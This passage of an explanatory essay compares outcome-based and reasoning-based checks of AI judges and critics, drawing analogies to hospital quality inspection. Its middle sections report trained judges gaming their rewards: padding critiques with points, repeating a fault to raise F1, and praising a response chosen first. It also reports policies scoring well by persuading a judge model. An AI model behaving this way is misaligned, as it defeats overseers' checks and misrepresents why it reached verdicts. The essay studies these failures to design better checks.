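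Rosenfeld tried to separate poor care from poor recording by sorting the reasons for marking care down according to whether poor recording could explain them. Hospitals tended to do well or badly on both groups of reasons, so the records did carry some information about care. Other investigators interviewed the doctors. In one study, the interviews changed the assessment of the need for admission or the length of stay in 12.6% of cases. But an interviewer still has to decide whether to believe a doctor who says the care was excellent, and asking a model to explain its verdict again has the same weakness.

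A better test is to change something that should not matter and see whether the verdict changes. *The Silent Judge* (2025) did this by adding labels to pairs of responses. Judges consistently favoured a response labelled as new (2025) over one labelled as old (1950). On a set of creative writing, swapping these labels shifted GPT-4o's verdicts by 16 percentage points and Gemini's by 4. Swapping labels that attributed one response to a human and the other to a language model shifted GPT-4o's verdicts by 16 points and Gemini's by 22.

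The study also measures whether the judges' explanations mention the labels, and its subtitle calls the bias "unacknowledged". If a judge prefers a story because of its date but writes only about the plot, a meta-judge may find every stated reason true and relevant. A reasoning check could catch other biases that are easier to see in the text. For example, *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) describes earlier work in which models preferred eloquent but less accurate answers and justified the choice by praising the style.

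Training can widen the gap between reasons and verdicts. When Wang and colleagues rewarded a judge only for correct verdicts, the share of its reasons that praised one response without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. They took this as a sign that the model often picked a winner first and then praised it, which is plausible, but the text alone can't establish that the choice came first. When they rewarded only the reasons, the judge gave verdicts inconsistent with its reasoning.

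Whether an evaluator's stated reasons influenced its verdict matters less when its critique guides a revision, because a true and useful reason helps the reviser either way. When the evaluator's scores are used to train a policy, the developer needs to know what affects the scores. Swapping labels or the order of responses tests this more directly than reading explanations.

### Gaming the reasoning check

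Process measures can be gamed too. For example, US regulators once scored hospitals on whether pneumonia patients received antibiotics within four hours of arriving. Doctors often can't be sure of the diagnosis that quickly. AHRQ PSNet notes that the diagnostic criteria are ambiguous and that doctors reading the same chest x-ray don't always agree. The rule encouraged doctors to diagnose and treat pneumonia before they were sure, and some of the patients turned out to have something else. The regulators later extended the limit to six hours.

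Suppose 100 patients arrive with a cough and fever, and 60 have pneumonia. A hospital that waits for test results treats 45 of the 60 in time and scores 75%. One that gives everyone antibiotics on arrival scores 100%, although 40 of its patients didn't need them. The score covers only patients with pneumonia, so in effect it measures recall but not precision, and the 40 unnecessary treatments don't lower it.

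*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, a paper from Alibaba, reports the same problem. In its 49-case test, the most accurate method used Gemini 2.5 Pro to measure recall, the share of the human critic's points that a critique recovered. This method agreed with the researchers' labels 94% of the time. But when they used recall as a training reward, the judge wrote far too many points, and its benchmark performance fell while its reward rose. A measure that works well on existing critiques can therefore fail once a model is trained to maximise it.

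The researchers switched to F1, but in long training runs the judge began to repeat itself. A critique that names the one fatal error along with two other arguments gets an F1 of 0.5, which just misses the pass mark. If the judge states the fatal error twice and the scoring model counts both, precision rises from 1/3 to 2/4 and F1 rises to 0.67, so the critique passes without adding anything new. The researchers then told the scoring model to check for repetition first.

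Wang and colleagues match reasons one to one, so a judge gets no credit for repeating a reason. But their training reward seems to let a judge add any number of vague or false reasons at the end of its list without penalty. For each of the judge's reasons that matches an expert's, the reward calculates the fraction of reasons up to and including that one that match. It then adds these fractions and divides by the number of expert reasons. With two expert reasons, a judge that matches them with its first and second reasons scores 1, and one that matches them with its first and third scores 0.83. Reasons after the last match don't affect the score.

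A checker can also become less accurate as the evaluator changes. Most of the Alibaba team's training data had no human critiques, so they trained another model to predict how well the judge's critique would match a human's. When they left this model fixed, its accuracy fell as the judge trained, because the judge's critiques became less like the ones the model was trained on. Its accuracy didn't fall when they kept updating it with new comparisons to human critiques. Testing a checker once, before training, therefore doesn't show that it will stay reliable.

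### Reasons missing from the human list

Rationale consistency and similar scores give no credit for a sound reason that the experts didn't mention. Wang and colleagues inspected 93 of their checklists and found that the checklists accurately reflected the experts' comments, but the inspection doesn't show that the comments were complete. The listed reasons may also depend on who was asked. The Alibaba researchers warn that their human critiques may not transfer to people with different regional or cultural preferences.

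Even if the experts omit some reasons, a ranking of models can still be right as long as the models find the missing reasons about equally often, because the omissions then lower every model's score by about the same amount. Otherwise, the model that finds the most missing reasons will lose the most.

Another reply is to check the unmatched reasons directly, as the meta-verifier does with faults in a proof, and add the valid ones to the list. Experts can often recognise a fault they missed, just as the labellers in the experiment by Saunders and colleagues found more hidden flaws with the help of model-written critiques. The experts should write their own lists first, or the models' suggestions may influence what they look for.

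### Critics that know more than their checkers

A more serious problem is that the critic may be more capable than whoever checks it. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) argues that a model that struggles to tell whether an answer is correct is unlikely to judge the reasoning behind it reliably. Such a checker may reject a sound objection it can't follow, or accept a false one that sounds expert.

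The argument is weaker when a critic points to something specific, because confirming a reported fault is easier than finding one. Developers can also ask critics for evidence, such as an input that makes a program fail, which a computer can test. This helps confirm that a reported fault is real, but it doesn't help a weaker checker notice what the critic has left out, and it is of little use for a claim such as "the ending is unearned".

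Baron and Hershey accepted that outcomes are a fair basis for judging a decision when the decision maker knows much more than the judge, especially if the decision maker has a motive to mislead. This suggests that a checker can also use outcomes as evidence when it doesn't understand a critic's bug report. If the repaired program passes a test that the original failed, the checker has some reason to believe the report, and more reason if the same reviser usually fails to repair the program without the critique.

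## Using outcomes and reasoning checks together

An evaluator judged only by outcomes gets credit for a bad critique when the reviser succeeds anyway, and one judged only by its reasoning gets credit for a sound critique that helps nobody. Using both methods can prevent some of these errors. A developer can reward an evaluator for its verdict and its reasons together, check whether an improvement came from the critique, or use poor outcomes to decide which critiques experts should read.

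### Two rewards for verdicts and reasons

Wang and colleagues, the Qwen researchers who introduced rationale consistency, trained judges with this reward:

reward = reasons score × verdict score

The verdict score is 1 if the judge picks the response that people preferred and 0 otherwise. The reasons score ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher when the judge recovers more of the experts' reasons and puts them nearer the top of its list. A zero on either score makes the reward zero, which Wang and colleagues call gating.

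*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, the Alibaba study of flawed critiques, adds a bonus instead:

reward = 1 + λ × (1 if the reasons pass, 0 if they fail), when the verdict is right

reward = 0, when the verdict is wrong

Here λ is a fixed weight between 0 and 1, and the reasons pass if they match a human critique well enough.

Suppose a judge writes four critiques of the same two responses, one for each combination of a correct or incorrect verdict with sound or flawed reasons. Sound reasons get full marks, flawed reasons get none, and λ is 0.5. The table also gives the advantage that the training algorithm GRPO would calculate, which is positive if training encourages the critique and negative if it discourages it.

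| Verdict | Reasons | Gated reward | Advantage | Reward with bonus | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Sound | 1 | +1.73 | 1.5 | +1.35 |
| Right | Flawed | 0 | −0.58 | 1 | +0.58 |
| Wrong | Sound | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −0.96 |
| Wrong | Flawed | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −0.96 |

The gated reward discourages a critique with a right verdict but flawed reasons as strongly as one with a wrong verdict. With the bonus, training still encourages the critique with flawed reasons and a right verdict, but less than one with sound reasons and a right verdict. But if all four verdicts were right, the bonus would also discourage the critiques with flawed reasons, while a reward for the verdict alone would give no training signal.

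Gating relies more heavily on the reasoning check than the bonus scheme does. If a judge reaches the right verdict through a sound reason that no expert listed, it may get no reward under gating but still gets 1 under the bonus scheme. The two studies used different models, data and tests, so their results don't show which reward is better.

### Results of gating

Wang and colleagues trained judges of two sizes with the gated reward and compared them with judges trained only on verdicts. Both tests measure the percentage of correct verdicts.

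| Judge | Training reward | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Verdict only | 83.6 | 70.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | Gated | 86.7 | 79.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Verdict only | 84.9 | 75.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Gated | 87.1 | 82.0 |

The larger judge gained 2.2 and 6.3 points, which the paper rounds up to 3 and 7. It improved most on JudgeBench's programming questions, from 76.2% to 95.2%. It did no better on mathematics in either test.

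The judges' reasons changed more than their verdicts. On expert comments from the same collection as the training data, rationale consistency was 25% before training, 21% after training on verdicts alone, and 37% after training with the gated reward. On creative writing, with different annotators, the figures were 24%, 17% and 25%, so rewarding reasons prevented the drop seen with verdict-only training but barely improved on the untrained model.

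Verdict-only training and training with the gated reward earned almost the same reward for verdicts, so a developer who monitored only that reward would not have noticed the reasons getting worse under verdict-only training. Reasons that praised one response without any comparison grew to 62% of the total under verdict-only training, but made up only 0.05% with the gated reward.

Each version of the larger judge then supplied the rewards for training a policy. On the creative-writing section of Arena-Hard-V2, the policy trained with the gated judge scored 69.1%, and the one trained with the verdict-only judge scored 62.0%. On the hard-prompts section, they scored 21.2% and 19.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. Another model judges the creative-writing section, so that result needs some caution. Liu and colleagues found that a small policy could score about 90% on that section by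 persuading the judge. Nothing suggests that the Qwen policy did this, but we can't rule it out from the score alone.

### Predicting the bonus without a human critique

Only 36,255 of the 164,062 training examples in the Alibaba study had a human critique. For the rest, the researchers trained a second model to predict the reward, as a single number, from the prompt, both responses and the judge's critique.

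1. The judge writes several critiques for each pair of responses.
2. Where a human critique exists, another model compares the judge's critique with it and calculates the reward.
3. The predictor learns from these rewards.
4. The updated predictor scores the critiques that have no human critique to compare with.
5. The judge learns from both sets of rewards.

In step 4, the reward for a right verdict is

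reward = 1 + max(0, prediction − 1),

and a wrong verdict still gets 0. A right verdict with a prediction of 1.3 earns 1.3, and one with a prediction of 0.8 earns 1. A low prediction can therefore remove the bonus but not the credit for a right verdict.

The researchers tested the predictor by hiding half of the human critiques. A judge that received the bonus on the half with critiques, and was rewarded only for its verdicts on the other half, did worse than one rewarded only for its verdicts on all the data. When the researchers used the predictor in place of the hidden critiques, the judge did about as well as one trained with all the human critiques.

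When trained on the full data, the 7-billion-parameter judge scored higher with the bonus than without it on all seven benchmarks. The paper reports an average accuracy of 64.8% with the bonus, but the seven scores average 63.4%, about 1.8 points above the 61.6% for verdict-only training. When the researchers also gave the bonus for sound reasons behind wrong verdicts, the average fell to 62.8%.

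A small gain in verdict accuracy can come with a larger difference in usefulness. In one experiment, a model wrote several programs for each problem in HumanEval+, a set of programming tasks with software tests. A judge chose one as the best, and the tests showed whether it worked.

| Programs to choose from | Chosen by the verdict-only judge | Chosen by the judge trained with the bonus |
|---|---|---|
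| 1 | 77.1% | 77.1% |
| 2 | 76.3% | 77.0% |
| 4 | 75.8% | 81.0% |
| 8 | 75.0% | 86.0% |

The verdict-only judge chose slightly worse programs than the model would have produced in a single attempt. The judge trained with the bonus did much better when it had more programs to choose from.

The bonus also led to more useful critiques. Gemini 2.5 Pro edited programs by making only the changes a critique asked for. After the edits, 87.2% of programs worked when the critiques came from the judge trained with the bonus, compared with 82.3% when they came from the verdict-only judge. The gap was smaller on mathematics problems (68.4% versus 67.0%).

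Finally, the researchers used each judge to train a policy and had four other models compare the two policies' responses. On average, these models preferred the policy trained with the bonus judge in 52.3% of comparisons and the other policy in 39.4%. The preferred policy's responses were also shorter, so a bias toward longer responses doesn't explain the result.

The method made each training step 26% slower for the 7-billion-parameter judge and 17% slower for a 32-billion-parameter one, when the reasons were scored while the judge was writing other critiques. Developers also have to pay for the human critiques and the model that compares them.

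### Tracing an improvement back to the critique

Gating and bonuses check the reasons and the verdict separately. For critiques that guide a rewrite, Kim and colleagues introduced a score in August 2026 that connects the reasons to the result. They call it TAIScore, for Targeted Actionable Improvement Score. A judge model, gpt-oss-120B, reads the request, the first response, the critique and the revision, and rates four things from 1 to 10:

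- whether the critique names a real and important weakness that the reviser can fix
- whether the reviser acts on the critique
- whether the revision improves the aspect that the critique was about
- whether the critique and revision stay faithful to the request.

The judge then gives a final score from 1 to 10, which becomes the critic's reward. The four ratings serve as working notes, and no formula combines them. The judge is instructed to give a low final score when the response improved for reasons unrelated to the critique.

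Kim and colleagues compared this with rewarding only better revisions and with rewarding only good critiques.

| What happens | Outcome only | Critique only | TAIScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| The critic names a real weakness and the reviser fixes it | High | High | High |
| The critique is vague, but the reviser improves the text anyway | High | Low | Low |
| The critic names a real weakness that the reviser can't fix | Low | High | Low |

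TAIScore therefore measures how useful a critique is to a particular reviser. A low score doesn't show that the critique is unsound.

In the experiment, Qwen3-8B was both the critic's starting model and the reviser. The table shows the reviser's scores out of 100 for its revisions and for its new first responses after it was trained on the successful revisions.

| Critic's training reward | Revisions, WritingBench | First responses after training, WritingBench | First responses after training, HelloBench creative texts | Key points covered in research reports after training |
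|---|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 73.3 | 72.3 (untrained) | 39.1 (untrained) | 71.9 (untrained) |
| Outcome only | 74.4 | 75.6 | 45.1 | 74.4 |
| Critique only | 74.2 | 75.2 | 49.8 | 74.2 |
| TAIScore | 75.1 | 76.0 | 53.8 | 75.2 |

TAIScore did better than both alternatives in every column of the table and on the study's three other measures of the trained model, but most of the differences are small. Revisions made with TAIScore scored 0.67 points higher than those made with the outcome-only critic, and those scored 1.14 points higher than revisions made without a critique. After training, TAIScore led by only 0.33 points on WritingBench, out of a total improvement of 3.63 points.

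The lead on HelloBench is larger, but those scores varied by about 2 to 4 points when the same trained models wrote new responses. Nobody repeated the training, so luck in training could also explain some of the smaller differences. Retraining the critic as the reviser improved seems to have mattered more than the choice of reward. It added 0.76 points on WritingBench, more than twice TAIScore's lead over the outcome-only reward.

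Human raters preferred responses from the TAIScore-trained model to those from the untrained model on 42 of 50 prompts. They did not compare the TAIScore-trained model with the models trained using the outcome-only or critique-only critics, so the only evidence that combining the two signals helps is from automatic scores.

The reward also depends on a model's judgment of what caused an improvement. To check that judgment, Kim and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 score 800 revisions independently. When both judges preferred one of two critiques of the same response, they chose the same one 77.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The scores therefore aren't peculiar to one judge, but both judges could make the same mistake about the cause.

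Outcome bias is one such mistake, and it can arise because the judge sees the revision while rating the critique. A developer could have the judge rate the critique before seeing the revision, or test more directly whether the critique caused the outcome by also running the reviser without the critique.

### Screening by outcome, then inspecting

TAIScore requires judging every critique. It can take less work to measure outcomes everywhere and inspect only where they look bad, as England did with its hospitals in 2013. After a scandal over poor care at the Mid Staffordshire trust, the government asked Bruce Keogh, the health service's medical director, to investigate trusts with persistently high death rates. *Review into the quality of care and treatment* (Keogh, 2013) describes how 14 trusts were selected and what the review found.

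A trust qualified for review if its mortality was unusually high for two consecutive years on either of England's two mortality ratios. The review then had three stages.

1. Analysts compiled data on each trust's mortality, patient experience, safety, staffing, effectiveness and leadership, and listed questions for the inspectors.
2. Teams of about 15 to 20 people, including doctors, nurses, managers and patients, spent two or three days at each trust. They later returned without warning.
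3. Regulators and the trust's leaders met to agree on a plan for improvement.

The inspectors found problems that the data had missed. The data had not shown nurse numbers to be a particular problem at eight of the trusts, but the inspectors often found too few nurses on the wards. They also found problems serious enough to close operating theatres immediately. They found problems at all 14 trusts, including many that had passed earlier inspections. The government's announcement, *Jeremy Hunt sets out plans to tackle mediocrity and inadequate leadership*, says that 11 of the 14 would go into special measures.

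These findings justify the inspections, but they don't show that the ratios identified the right trusts. Keogh did not inspect a comparison group with normal mortality, which might have had similar problems. The inspectors also knew why each trust had been chosen, and this may have influenced what they looked for. In a later study that Keogh had commissioned, Hogan and colleagues found little connection between the ratios and avoidable deaths.

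*National hospital mortality surveillance system* (Cecil, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2018) describes a larger English programme, which issued alerts about high mortality for particular diagnoses and operations. The hospital regulator pursued 154 of the 204 alerts examined from 2011 to 2013. In these cases, the trusts' own investigations found care that could be improved in 69%, failings that might have affected patients' outcomes in 25%, and problems with how diagnoses were recorded in half. The programme has the same gap, because Cecil and colleagues could not tell whether similar reviews at trusts without alerts would have found as many problems.

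### What screening asks of an outcome measure

To be worth using for screening, an outcome measure has to find problems sufficiently more often than random selection would. It doesn't have to rank hospitals or critics accurately. Inspection can correct the measure's false alarms but not its misses, because only flagged cases are inspected.

Requiring two bad years in a row removes most flukes. If an average trust has a 1 in 40 chance of an unusually high ratio in any year through luck alone, it has a 1 in 1,600 chance of two in a row. But the rule doesn't remove errors that recur every year, such as poor recording of patients' illnesses. Keogh noted that the two ratios produced "two completely different lists" of trusts, so requiring a bad result on both would have selected none. He also warned that poor care doesn't always affect mortality, and advised the regulator to use other signs too.

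A developer could screen critiques in a similar way.

1. Have the same reviser work on each response with and without the critique, several times.
2. Flag critiques that repeatedly make the result worse, and sudden improvements that might come from gaming.
3. Mix the flagged critiques with a random sample of the others.
4. Have experts check the reasons without knowing which critiques were flagged or how the revisions scored.

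The random sample shows how much the screen misses. Suppose 100 of 1,000 critiques contain a false reason. Experts who read 100 critiques at random would find about 10 of these. If the screen flags 100 critiques and 30 of them contain a false reason, experts who read the flagged critiques would find three times as many, but they would miss the 70 among the other 900. A random sample of 90 of those 900 would contain about seven, from which the developer could estimate that the screen missed about 70 in total.

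A strong reviser can reach the right answer despite a false critique, such as the step-5 critique of the pencil problem, so the outcome doesn't reveal the error. Because the same critique would mislead a weaker reviser, using revisers of different strengths would catch more false critiques.

### When each method is more useful

| Condition | Favours outcome validation | Favours a reasoning check | A way to use both |
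|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth available | A program can mark the final answer | There is no answer key, but experts can say what a good critique should contain | Reward reasons as well as verdicts when a verdict is easy to guess |
| Delay | A single revision shows the effect | The effect appears only after training a policy | Check reasons during training and test the policy at intervals |
| Cost | Revisions are cheap and a program marks them | Each outcome needs a full training run | Screen by outcome, then have experts read the flagged critiques and a random sample |
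| Checker weaker than the critic | The checker can't follow the reasons but can test the result | The critic makes specific claims that the checker can confirm one at a time | Use a bonus instead of gating, so that a checker's mistake costs a right verdict less |
| Pressure to game | An answer key or software test decides the result | The evaluator can influence how the outcome is scored | Keep some checks out of training and have people read random samples |
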